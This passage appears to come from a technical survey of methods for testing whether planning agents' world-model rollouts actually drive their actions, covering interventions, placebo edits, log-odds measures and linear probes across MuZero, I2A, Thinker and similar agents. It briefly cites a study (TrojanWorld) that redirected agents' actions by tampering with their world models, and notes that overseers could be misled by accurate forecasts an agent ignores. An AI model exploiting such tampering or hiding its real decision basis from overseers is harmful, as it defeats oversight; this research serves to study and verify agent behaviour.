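| 4 | 0.62 | 0.73 | both right | 0.03 |

The prior and the search have different top actions in only one round, although the search moves the prior towards right in all four. The earlier checkpoints show that the search switched to right first and the prior followed. A researcher who tested only the final agent would see both favour right and might conclude that the search had done nothing.

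This order is suggestive, but the prior might have learned to turn right without the search, for example from the value function. To check, researchers could train a second copy of the agent but exclude the search results for chosen states from the prior's training. If the second prior still came to prefer the same actions in those states, it did not need those search results to learn them, although it could have generalised from searches in similar states.

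## Changing the world model or its predictions

When search changes the action an agent would have taken from its prior alone, the predicted events may not be the cause. A more direct test changes the world model's predictions while keeping the rest of the trained agent and its search the same. If the content of the rollouts determines the action, a researcher can work out in advance how the action should change.

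### From the whole model to one prediction

The table lists four interventions, starting with the broadest.

| Intervention | What it changes | Expected result if content drives the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with the true simulator | Every prediction becomes correct | New choices wherever the model's errors had put the actions in the wrong order |
| Corrupt the dynamics | Many predictions become wrong | More bad choices as the corruption grows, unless it affects all actions equally |
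| Swap rollouts between two states | Every prediction in one search | The action that the imported rollouts favour |
| Edit one predicted reward or state | One branch of one search | A switch towards or away from that branch once the edit is large enough |

Replacing the whole learned model with the simulated environment is often the easiest option, because researchers can usually save and restore the environment's state. But the action will stay the same wherever the learned model already ranked the actions correctly, so an unchanged action may mean either that the agent ignores its rollouts or that its model was good enough.

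A researcher can corrupt a model's predictions by exchanging actions. When the search evaluates a left turn, the researcher gives the dynamics function a right turn, and vice versa. Every imagined state is then one that the model produces in normal use, but it is attached to the wrong action. Adding noise to the predicted states is a more obvious method, but it can produce states unlike any the agent met in training. At the junction with 900 simulations, exchanging the actions would give left right's value of 0.6 and right left's value of 0.5, so the robot should turn left instead of right.

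For a swap between states, it helps to pick two junctions where the prior is the same but the rollouts favour different turns. The researcher can then start the dynamics function from the other junction's encoded state and let the search run normally. Copying the other junction's finished search tree may not work, because the search selects branches using the values found so far and may need imagined states that the copied tree doesn't contain.

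*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that ran rollouts through a learned model and followed the one with the highest predicted reward. In one episode, an apple was in view, but the agent turned round and walked the other way. The rollouts included a path to the apple, but the agent rejected it because the learned reward function did not respond to apples. To confirm this explanation, a researcher could restore the same state, raise the predicted reward for reaching the apple and change nothing else. The agent should then go to the apple.

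If the agent has a policy prior, the edit must also be large enough to cross the threshold the prior sets. At the junction, with 900 simulations, the agent turns right only if right's value leads by about 0.05. Lowering that value from 0.60 to 0.56 should therefore leave the turn unchanged, while lowering it to 0.54 should change it.

### Searching with the true model

The simulator swap by Hamrick and colleagues, described earlier, kept MuZero's value function in place. In another study, He and colleagues removed the value function, which shows more clearly what the learned model contributes. They trained 30 MuZero agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; 30 for 1 million steps on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, in which the agent lands a spacecraft; and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout.

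They first checked the models' accuracy by comparing the total reward a model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment gave. Predictions were almost exact for short sequences, but errors grew with length, even for actions the agent tended to take, and were larger for sequences it was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the agent's later, better policies. A deeper search in one of those models would not have revealed how good the later policies were.

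The researchers then ran MuZero's search with the learned model and with the true one, with and without the policy prior. The version without the prior, which they call free search, gives every action the same prior probability. Instead of using the value function, the search continued each simulation with random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards. Simulations could run for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

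| Environment | Learned model with the prior | Learned model in free search |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations | Works to some degree after some training, but much worse than the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations | Fails completely |
| Breakout | Improves with more simulations, but never beats the prior alone | Fails completely |

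Even where the learned model improved on the prior, the true model showed that much larger improvements were possible.

In free search without a value function, only the model's predictions distinguish one action from another, so the difference in returns between the learned and true models in Cart Pole must come from the content of the rollouts. Switching search off can't isolate this effect, because it removes the computation along with the content. However, the Cart Pole result applies to a modified search, and He and colleagues report returns, so we don't know how often the swap changed an action.

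The length of the simulations may have contributed to the failures. MuZero's model was trained to predict 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Simulations could run to 1.6 times that length in Cart Pole, where free search partly worked, but to about 6 times in Breakout and 13 times in Lunar Lander.

He et al. think the prior helps by keeping the search where the model is accurate. Early in training on Cart Pole, search guided by the prior stayed closer to the prior's choices than free search did, and the model made smaller errors along the paths the guided search explored. Hamrick et al. had attributed a similar failure, in breadth-first search, to errors in the value function. But free search failed without using a value function, so errors in the model's predictions can be enough to cause such a failure.

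### Why the gap differs from Hamrick and colleagues' result

In all three environments that He and colleagues tested, MuZero with its normal search, including the value function, did substantially better than its prior alone throughout training. Hamrick and colleagues had found a median loss of only 9.7 points when they switched search off. He and colleagues suggest that the priors in the earlier study may have converged to the best policy, leaving search little to improve. They don't explain why their own gap was larger.

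He and colleagues compared the search with the prior at many points during training, including early ones when the prior did not yet match the search. Hamrick and colleagues compared them after training.

The choice of tasks probably also matters. The loss on Acrobot is much larger than the median. As in Acrobot, a few wrong actions can ruin an episode of Cart Pole or Lunar Lander, and both studies sampled actions from the prior. Suppose the prior and the visit counts both give a wrong action a 5% share. An agent that samples from the prior takes that action about 10 times in 200 steps. If the search samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the visit shares before rescaling them, the chance falls to 0.3% per step, or about once in two episodes. The search would then look much better than the prior without having found a better action.

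In Breakout, the normal search beat the prior, but the version that used random continuations did not. The value function may account for much of the gap between the two searches. Random play is a poor way to judge a position in a game where one missed ball costs a life, so this comparison can't show how much the learned model contributes to the normal search.

### Replacing predictions with real outcomes

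Returns measure whether better predictions help, but not how many choices they change. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* with LeWorldModel, which plans by comparing predicted end states with an encoded goal. They took 64 starting states in each of four tasks and, for each state, 300 candidate action sequences from the last round of the planner's search. They ran every candidate in the simulator, then ranked the candidates twice, once using the model's predicted end state and once using its encoding of the real end state.

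The two top-30 lists shared only 2.6 to 4.1 candidates on average, depending on the task, while two random lists would share 3. In PushT, where the agent moves an object into position, using the real outcomes raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the candidates' actual success from 0.19 to 0.63. In Reacher, where the agent moves a jointed arm, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.98. In a block-moving task, both rankings were almost unrelated to success, so the problem there was how the model compared states with the goal.

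A planner that refits its search to the best 30 candidates would therefore have used an almost entirely different set. Its next action might still have been similar, because candidates from the last round of a search tend to be alike and the planner averages them.

For four other kinds of world model, Min and colleagues split the prediction error into the part shared by all candidates from the same state and the part that differs between candidates. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the differences improved the ranking of candidates more than correcting the shared error did. Researchers who corrupt a model should therefore measure how much they have changed the differences between actions, because a large overall error may have little effect on which action is chosen.

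*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests a planner that searches, after an event, for the command that would have reached a goal in that same event, such as the heading that would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it met. With the same frozen networks, the planner succeeded in 35–69% of events when its predictions took account of the observed outcome, and in 9–25% when they did not. The predictions must therefore have changed the selected command in many events. But the observed outcome also provides information about the current, which seems to matter more than an accurate model, since a planner that had access to the simulator but not the outcome succeeded in only 14–23% of events.

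### Keeping the edit out of the prior

An edit can also affect the action other than through the rollouts. MuZero's policy prior and rollouts share an encoder, so editing the encoder changes both.

In the earlier trolley example, the robot changed its turn when both the prior and the rollouts reflected the trolley, but not when only the rollouts did. A researcher who edited the encoder and credited the rollouts with the changed turn would overstate their separate effect.

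To isolate the effect of the rollouts, the researcher gives the original encoded state to the prior and an edited copy to the dynamics function, then runs the search. Any change in the action must then have come through the rollouts. In TD-MPC2, editing the imagined states can also change the action that the prior supplies at the end of each rollout, but this still counts as an effect of the rollouts.

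Tests on Dreamer need more careful interpretation, because editing its encoder, or the recurrent network that summarises the past, can change the action by changing the actor's input, even though the agent runs no rollouts when it acts. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) redirected agents' actions by altering only the world model, but they count the encoder as part of the world model, so this result alone doesn't show that altered rollouts changed the actions.

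Researchers can check the method on a frozen Dreamer agent. If they edit only the imagined steps and not the summary of real ones, the actor's next action should stay exactly the same. If the action changes, the edit has leaked into the actor's input.

### Accurate predictions and predictions that matter

A world model's accuracy does not show whether the agent uses its predictions, though researchers often judge world models by accuracy. *Intervention fidelity*, the relevant kind of accuracy here, measures how closely an action's effects in the world model match its effects in the environment. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) checks it in three stages, or gates.

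1. *Capture*: can a simple readout recover a quantity that matters to the task, such as running speed, from the model's encoding of real observations?
2. *Real-effect resolvability*: when the agent takes a different action in the environment, can the readout detect the difference in the encoded real outcome?
3. *Propagation*: does the model's imagined outcome show the same difference?

A model's result at the third gate can be interpreted only if the model has passed the first two, because otherwise a wrong answer could come from the readout.

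Vakalis applied this audit to three trained copies of LeWorldModel on Cheetah, a simulated running body, for outcomes five steps ahead. The scores below are R² values, where 1 is perfect and a negative score means the predictions were worse than predicting that the action has no effect.

| Quantity | Score of the three copies |
|---|---|
| Current speed, from real observations | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Real effect of an action on speed | 0.13 to 0.20 |
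| Imagined effect of an action on speed | −6.33 to −3.36 |

The imagined effects were worse than no prediction at all, although the models represented the current speed reasonably well. Across all features, the imagined change pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, but its speed component was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. This problem could easily go unnoticed in an overall error score.

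The severe failure occurred in only some cases. On Cheetah, five copies of another model, PreJEPA, predicted almost no effect rather than a badly wrong one. When the task was to spin an object with a finger, only one of three copies of LeWorldModel scored below 0. But in every case that reached the third gate, the imagined outcomes were less accurate than the encoded real ones.

Vakalis also used a simpler measure to examine five published TD-MPC2 models of different sizes. The measure decodes several task quantities from imagined states and compares them with the simulator's values. Models with larger errors on these quantities earned lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), while the error in predicted reward was small and nearly the same in all five. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the largest error on the task quantities and its return collapsed.

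With five models, a correlation of −0.90 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other except for one swapped pair of neighbours. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.90 or lower would occur in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time. However, the models aren't independent because they share a training recipe, and Vakalis treats the result as a warning sign from one task.

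This pattern is consistent with TD-MPC2 following its rollouts, since bad predictions would then lead to bad actions. But the five models also have different priors and value functions, and either could explain the lower returns. Running each model from its prior alone, without planning, would help separate these explanations. If the largest model's return recovered, its rollouts would be a likely cause of the collapse.

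Vakalis does not claim that inaccurate effects cause planners to fail, and notes that being able to read a quantity from a model's state does not show that a planner uses it. High fidelity does not guarantee high returns either, since a tiny error can change the choice when two actions are almost equally good. TD-MPC2's imagined effects could not be judged because three separately trained copies each failed one of the first two gates of the three-gate audit.

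Whether a world model is accurate and whether the agent uses it need separate tests. If an agent follows an inaccurate model, its rollouts explain why it acted but are poor forecasts of what will happen. If it ignores an accurate model, an overseer could be impressed by accurate forecasts that had no influence on the action.

### How long an edit lasts

A researcher who edits an imagined state needs the edit to last until the planner scores the rollout. If the model's next few predictions remove the edit's effect, the action may stay the same even in an agent that depends heavily on its rollouts.

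*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) measured how long an edit to an imagined step lasts in three world models that carry information forward in different ways. DIAMOND generates images from the last four frames, DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory, and STORM uses a transformer that stores its history. The researchers ran each model on Crafter (a survival game), Cartpole and CoinRun (a platform game). They made one edit, then let the model predict eight more steps without further changes. The edited and unedited rollouts used the same actions and random noise.

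The main edit was a form of *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input. Here the replacement came from the real observation for that moment, which was expected to correct the prediction. The edit improved the average quality of the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but the benefit shrank over time in five of them. In one CoinRun example, it raised STORM's accuracy at predicting terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the gain had fallen from 24.2 points to 8.7.

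The effect of an edit can also grow over later steps. In Cartpole, the same kind of correction improved DIAMOND's prediction by 6.0 points at first and by 12.7 points eight steps later. A researcher who checks only the edited step could therefore overestimate or underestimate the change that reaches the planner.

Yao and colleagues tested which components carried the effect forward by restoring one component to its unedited value on the next step. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest frame removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, most of the effect remained when they restored the sampled part of the state but disappeared when they restored the recurrent memory. In STORM, both the current state and the stored history carried the effect. A test that edits Dreamer's imagined state but resets its recurrent memory would therefore probably find little effect, regardless of how the agent uses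 its rollouts.

Edits that do not rely on the real observation worked much worse. The researchers fitted ten kinds of automatic editor to training examples, and the best beat the direct replacement in only one of the nine combinations. Of 90 fitted editors, 68 did worse on new episodes than on the episodes used to select them, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. An editor meant to add "an obstacle on the left" to a rollout could fail in the same way, so researchers should check the edited predictions before looking at the action.

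*RolloutFaith* held all actions fixed, so it shows whether an edit stays in a rollout, but not whether the edit would change an agent's choice. How long an edit must last depends on the planner. TD-MPC2's rollouts have only three steps, but an edit may have to last much longer in a deep MuZero search.

### Finding which errors matter

When an agent fails because its world model is wrong, most of the model's errors may not have contributed to the failure. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the few that did. The method replays a failed episode many times, each time repairing the model's errors at only some time steps and recording the return.

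A step's score is a *Shapley value*, the average change in return from repairing that step when different sets of other steps are also repaired. This handles overdetermination, which repairing one step at a time would miss. Suppose either of two errors is enough to lose a point. Repairing only one changes nothing, but repairing both restores the point, and the method gives each error half the credit.

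Testing every set of steps would be impossible in a long episode, so the method divides the episode into blocks, discards those that make no difference and subdivides the rest. It relies on the important errors being few and having effects in the same direction. If a helpful error and a harmful one fell in the same block, their effects could cancel out and the method might discard both.

In one experiment, a trained policy scored 21 at Pong in the normal game and 15 when the screen went black at random moments. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, lowered the score, which didn't fall until more than 50 steps after the first. The method identified both blackouts. It also found planted errors in a simple grid world with episodes of up to a million steps and in two altered versions of CoinRun, one in which coins subtracted points instead of adding them and one in which wind cut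 jumps short. In every setting, repairing the identified steps restored the full return.

Li and colleagues did not use learned world models. They treated the normal game as the model and the altered game as reality, and the policies reacted to the screen without planning. Their results show which errors in an environment affected the return, but not whether an agent used its rollouts.

Researchers could use the same method to test a planning agent within a single decision. They would hold the real state fixed, repair different sets of imagined steps and record the action the search selects instead of the return. If the robot turned right whenever they corrected its prediction that the left-hand corridor was clear, and otherwise turned left whichever other predictions they repaired, then that prediction determined the turn. The repaired states are also less likely to be strange inputs, because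 the replacements come from real outcomes.

### Unnatural inputs and placebo edits

Any edit can change an action simply by producing inputs unlike anything seen in training. A value function learns from the imagined states that its world model normally produces. If a researcher pushes a hidden state far outside that range, the value function may return an arbitrary number, and the search may choose an action based on it. The changed action is then weak evidence of how the agent uses normal rollouts.

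Editing a single value can change an agent's choice between two actions without changing its predictions about either. MuZero rescales values to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the search. Suppose the junction has a third corridor, straight ahead, with a value of 0.4 and a very low prior probability. Left and right are worth 0.5 and 0.6, so after rescaling they differ by 0.5. If a researcher sets the value of going straight to −10, that difference shrinks to about 0.01. With 900 simulations, right needs a lead of about 0.05 to overcome left's higher prior, so the robot would now turn left instead of right.

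The control for this is a *placebo edit*, which disturbs the same part of the agent as the real edit, by the same amount and at the same moment, but should not affect the agent's choice if that choice depends on the content of the imagined rollout. Which placebo is suitable depends on the real edit.

| Real edit | Matched placebo |
|---|---|
| Lower right's value by 0.2 | Lower every action's value by 0.2 |
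| Add an obstacle to an imagined state | Make an equally large change to an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a wall |
| Import rollouts that favour the other turn | Import rollouts from a different junction that favour the same turn |

Lowering all values equally is an especially useful placebo in MuZero because the search depends only on the differences between them. If the action still changes, the researcher probably applied the edit incorrectly.

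For hidden states, Yao and colleagues compared each fitted editor with a random change of the same size. A fitted editor beat direct replacement only with DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where it improved later predictions by 3.22 points, compared with 0.24 for the random change. The benefit therefore depended on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

However, random changes may be too weak a control. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a random direction will mostly miss the few that strongly affect the value function. A stricter control is the difference between two real states, such as the same corridor with different wall colours, because the network already responds to changes of that kind.

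Placebos also make the result easier to quantify. Suppose an edit that should favour right is tested in 1,000 states where the robot normally turns left. The robot switches to right in 300 states after the real edit and in 60 after the placebo. The edit's content accounts for a net increase of 240 switches, or 24% of the states. If the placebo had produced 280 switches, the real edit would have been only slightly more effective than an arbitrary disturbance, even though it changed the action in 30% of the states.

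Researchers can also check this by varying the size of the edit. If the agent weighs rollout values according to its search rule, its action should change near the calculated threshold, which moves when the researcher changes the search budget or the prior. If the action changed only because the edited input was unnatural, the change would not be expected to track that threshold.

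## Agents that can ignore their rollouts

In tree search, a fixed formula turns imagined values into visit counts, so a researcher can calculate how large an edit must be to change the action. Other agents pass their rollouts to a neural network that learns what to do with them. After training, that network might follow the rollouts closely, use only their first few steps or ignore them. Reading the code is therefore enough to confirm that rollouts affect the action in MuZero, but not in these agents.

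### A network that reads rollouts

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early agent of this kind, the I2A, which chooses each action as follows.

1. A world model, trained beforehand and then frozen, produces one rollout for each available action. A small network that imitates the agent's own policy picks the later actions in each rollout.
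2. A recurrent network, the *rollout encoder*, reads each rollout's predicted images and rewards from the last step back to the first and compresses them into a list of numbers.
3. The *model-free path*, an ordinary image-processing network, receives only the real observation.
4. A final network combines the outputs of the encoder and the model-free path into action probabilities.

If the final network gave the encoder's numbers no weight, the I2A would act like a standard agent without a world model.

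The I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels with five-step rollouts, while a standard model-free network solved less than 60%. But the I2A also has more parameters and does more computation per move, so Weber and colleagues trained several other agents for comparison.

| Agent | Result in Sokoban | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network with every layer doubled | 70% solved | Whether added parameters explain the gain |
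| I2A with a copy model, which returns the current image as its prediction | Far worse than the I2A | Whether added computation explains the gain |
| I2A with a poor world model | About as good as the I2A | Whether the rollouts must be accurate |
| I2A without predicted rewards | Worse at first, but close to 80% after 3 billion steps | Whether predicted images are enough |

The doubled network had slightly more parameters than the I2A, so size alone can't explain the difference. The copy model is a stricter control because it keeps the I2A's architecture, trainable parameters and amount of computation, but the observation never changes during its rollouts.

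This control matters a lot in MiniPacman, where Weber and colleagues trained agents on five tasks with different rewards. The last column below is the share of the I2A's gain over the standard network that the copy model achieved.

| Task | Standard network | Copy model | I2A | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 192 | 919 | 859 | 109% |
| Avoid | −16 | 3 | 23 | 49% |
| Hunt | −35 | 33 | 334 | 18% |
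| Ambush | −40 | −30 | 294 | 3% |
| Rush | 1.3 | 178 | 214 | 83% |

On the Regular task, the I2A scored more than four times as much as the standard network, but the copy model, which makes no predictions, scored even higher. In Hunt and Ambush, where the player has to catch ghosts, nearly all of the gain required a world model that makes predictions.

The poor model had too few parameters, and its errors accumulated until objects disappeared or appeared twice. Weber and colleagues conclude that the encoder learned to ignore the later steps of these rollouts and use the earlier ones. The other results support this. An I2A that ignored its rollouts completely should have scored about as well as the standard network or the copy model, but the I2A with the poor model did much better. When the researchers removed the encoder and the model-free path and chose actions by predicted return, performance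 with the poor model collapsed.

All of these agents trained from the start with their own kind of rollout, so the comparisons also reflect how the rollouts affected learning. Weber and colleagues suggest that the I2A's predictions helped it explore MiniPacman more effectively. If so, it learned from better experience, and some of its advantage might remain even if its rollouts no longer affected its actions.

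The copy model does not show whether the I2A's world model helped only through its predictions. The world model had learned from recorded play before the agent's training began, so it could also have supplied useful features of the current image. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) helps to separate these two contributions. It describes a later version of the agent whose world model predicts compact latent states, and a copy control that fills every imagined step with the trained model's encoding of the present. In a simplified Ms. Pacman, this control did better than an agent with an untrained world model but substantially worse than the full agent, so the pretrained features helped and predictions of the future helped further.

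Buesing and colleagues also found that world models that represented uncertainty predicted the game better but produced much worse agents. They suspect that five random rollouts per decision gave the agent inputs that varied too much to learn from.

### Learning what to imagine and when

The I2A runs the same number of rollouts before every action. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent learn which futures to examine. Before each real action, the agent takes 19 steps inside its world model. At each step, it picks an imagined action and decides whether to return to the present state, which it must do after five steps. It receives the mean and highest return found through each action, the number of visits to each and the probabilities from a simpler base policy. It could use these inputs to learn something like tree search, or it could ignore the rollouts and copy the base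 policy.

After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. Chung and colleagues then took an agent trained with 19 imagined steps and varied that number during testing. Planning still improved its results considerably over the base policy. This test avoids retraining, but the agent's input includes a counter for the current step, so stopping early also puts the agent in a situation it never encountered in training.

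When agents were trained with fewer imagined steps, nine were enough for the best performance, but an agent trained with none did worse than the ordinary agent without a world model. The Thinker design evidently puts an agent at a disadvantage when it can't imagine anything, so a comparison with the agent trained with none would exaggerate the value of rollouts.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, studied an agent that also decides whether to imagine. The agent is a recurrent network of 100 units. It has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a 4 × 4 maze and then return to it from random places as often as possible. At each point it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a rollout of its own policy, which takes 120 milliseconds. A rollout has up to eight imagined moves and stops early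 if it reaches the goal. The network then receives the imagined moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal. After training, the agents ran rollouts on about 30% of their steps.

The researchers froze the weights of five trained agents and made each agent run a set number of rollouts just after it first found the goal. They then allowed no further rollouts and counted the moves the agent needed to get back. Agents needed steadily fewer moves as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. A rollout also gives a recurrent network extra steps of computation, which alone could improve its choice. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same weights but with the rollouts' results set to zero. The improvement was much smaller, so most of the benefit came from what the rollouts contained.

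In two further tests of the agent's decisions about when to imagine, agents that couldn't run rollouts collected fewer rewards, and so did agents that ran the usual number at random times.

### Removing imagination before or after training

Training an agent without imagination can give a different result from removing imagination after the agent has learned to use it. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) includes both tests. It presents Agima, a single large model that proposes actions and generates images of their results. In its basic form, Agima observes the real scene, proposes a move, generates an image of the outcome, proposes the next move from that image, and so on. In the tests below, it can plan and execute five moves between real observations. The researchers trained it on simple versions of four tasks and tested it on harder versions, such as Sokoban with four boxes instead of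 two.

The table shows success rates. The comparison agent, No Imagine, started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same task data, but it produced its five moves without any images. The other rows all use one trained Agima model per task, with different images replacing its predictions.

| Condition | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze2D | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Imagine, trained separately | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |
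| Agima with its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Agima with blank grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Agima with the last real image repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Agima with true images of the outcomes | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

No Imagine and Agima differ in several ways that could contribute to the gap between them. No Imagine did less computation before acting, and it never practised predicting images, which might itself have taught Agima how boxes and ghosts move. The comparisons within Agima don't have this problem. The true images are the most informative substitute, because the other two could cause failures by being misleading or unfamiliar. A repeated image, for example, wrongly shows that the last move had no effect. The true images more than doubled success in Pacman and PushT, so the agent's later moves must depend on what the images show.

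In Maze2D, the agent that trained without images (No Imagine) succeeded 23% of the time. The agent that trained with images and then had them replaced (Agima) succeeded only 8% of the time, because it had learned to rely on them. Replacing the images therefore measures how much a particular trained agent depends on them, rather than how well an agent can do without imagination, which retraining shows.

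In Agima's basic format, the imagined images can't affect the first of the five moves, because the model proposes that move before generating any image and later executes it unchanged. The images can affect only the other four, largely by helping the model keep track of where everything is between real observations.

Another version imagines two complete plans before choosing one. On puzzles with delayed traps, where the agent saw no real images along the way, this raised success from 22% to 60% with two boxes but lowered it from 27% to 24% with four. A version that could use either format was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving puzzles. When the agent imagined a second plan, the first imagined plan had failed in 32% of cases before this training and in all cases afterwards. The agent seems to have learned to check the imagined outcome before deciding whether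 to imagine a second plan. Changing the final image of a failed plan to show success would test this directly.

### World models offered as tools

Agents may also have access to a world model without having learned to use one. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and date from 2025 or earlier. In the four tasks that required actions, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so wrong forecasts could not explain a failure. The table shows average results over these tasks for five of the models.

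| Model | Episodes with a simulation | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Success fell for six of the nine models and rose for two. GPT-5 never used the tool on questions about images, where a video generator supplied the forecasts.

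Average success measures the effect of offering simulations, which can be much smaller than the effect of using them. GPT-5 ran a simulation in about a fifth of its episodes. If the offer made no difference in the rest, its overall gain of one point would mean a gain of about five points in the episodes where it did simulate.

Llama-4-Maverick simulated in almost every episode and did worse. Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated actions in a loop or kept replanning without making progress, and they estimated the misuse of forecasts at roughly 15%. These explanations are tentative because another language model helped assign them. Agents also succeeded less often when they called the simulator more, but they may call it more when a task is going badly.

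When the researchers required a simulation before each action, performance dropped further. Part of this drop may come from their published procedure, which counts simulated and real steps towards the same limit. An agent that simulates every move first can therefore make only half as many real moves. A fairer test would limit only the real moves. The result is good evidence that these models gained little from the tool, but weak evidence about whether a requested forecast changed the next action.

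### Swapping the rollout while holding the observation fixed

The most direct test for an agent that learns to read its rollouts is to change only the rollout. The researcher records the agent's action probabilities with its own rollout, then restores the same observation and any memory, substitutes a rollout from another state or one with the opposite outcome, and records the probabilities again. The agent isn't retrained, and it does the same amount of computation both times.

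Jensen and colleagues came close to this test. With the agent's history held fixed, they drew rollouts until they got one that reached the goal, or one that did not. They measured the agent's probability of taking the rollout's first imagined move before and after the agent received the result. Successful rollouts raised that probability, and unsuccessful ones lowered it. Extra computation can't easily explain changes in opposite directions. The rollouts also weren't unnatural inputs, because the agent could have produced any of them itself.

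However, the successful and unsuccessful rollouts also differed in their moves. Giving the agent the same imagined moves twice, with only the goal signal reversed, would show whether it responds to the predicted outcome. The published result is an average change in probability, which doesn't show how often the rollout changed the agent's action.

The same researchers analysed recordings from rats, whose brain activity at rest sometimes traces a path through a maze. A rat's next move matched the first step of such a path more often when the path led to the goal. But the researchers couldn't change the path traced by a rat's brain activity while keeping its intentions the same, so the rat may already have been planning to go that way.

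What the researcher has to replace depends on the agent.

- In the I2A, the new rollouts go to the encoder while the model-free path keeps the real image. Reversing only the predicted rewards might miss an effect, since the I2A can also learn to work from imagined images alone.
- Thinker can remember earlier imagined steps, so the substitution has to start with the first of them. Changing only the final summary would leave the original results in its memory.
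- In Agima's basic format, the researcher should measure the second move or a later one.
- For a model with a simulator tool, the researcher can edit the returned result and sample the next action many times.

An invented example shows how to read the results. Three robots at a junction each turn left with probability 0.80, and a researcher gives them different rollouts.

| Rollouts supplied | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
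|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New ones from the same state | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| From another junction where left is clear | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| From another junction where left is blocked | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Robot A responds to what the rollouts show about the left turn. Robot B doesn't respond to the rollouts in this state. Robot C responds to any rollout from elsewhere, whatever it shows, so the test needs a placebo as well as a reversed outcome.

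Small changes in probability can hide a strong influence when the agent is already nearly certain. It is therefore better to compare log-odds, where p is the probability of turning left with the original rollout and p′ is the probability with the substitute:

shift = ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.97 is a shift of about −1.1 in log-odds, large enough to reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.25.

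Robot B may still be able to use its rollouts. Its model-free path might favour left so strongly that no rollout could change which way it turns. To check, the researcher can give the model-free path an image from a junction where that path has no clear preference and repeat the swap. If Robot B now turns away from the blocked corridor, it can use its rollouts, but its model-free preference outweighed them at the original junction.

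## Intervening on plans inside agents without explicit rollouts

The tests so far all rely on the program producing rollouts at a known step and storing them in a known place. Some agents have no such step, such as the DRC agent in Chung and colleagues' Sokoban study, which learns from reward alone and runs no search. If it plans, the plan is somewhere in its internal activity. A researcher has to find a candidate plan there before changing it, and then show that the intervention affected the agent's actions by changing the plan.

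### Finding a candidate plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent with three ConvLSTM layers. These are recurrent layers that keep a memory for every square of the board and update it from the neighbouring squares. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board. Before each action, the agent runs all three layers three times, and each run is called an internal *tick*.

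The researchers guessed that a plan consists of two facts about each square. The *agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either can be "never" if the agent won't make that move.

To look for these facts, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activity. For each of the five possible answers k, a probe has 32 weights w(k), which it multiplies by the activity g at the square:

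score(k) = w(k) · g

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it can't compute much itself. Comparison probes that received the raw board instead of the network's activity did far worse. Probes that also received the activity at the eight surrounding squares did hardly any better than the original probe, so the network stores the information about each square mainly at that square.

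Across the whole board, the predicted directions mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw several of these routes grow at the same time from tick to tick, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the first route would have blocked a corridor with a box, and a longer route replaced it within a few ticks. Many of these examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

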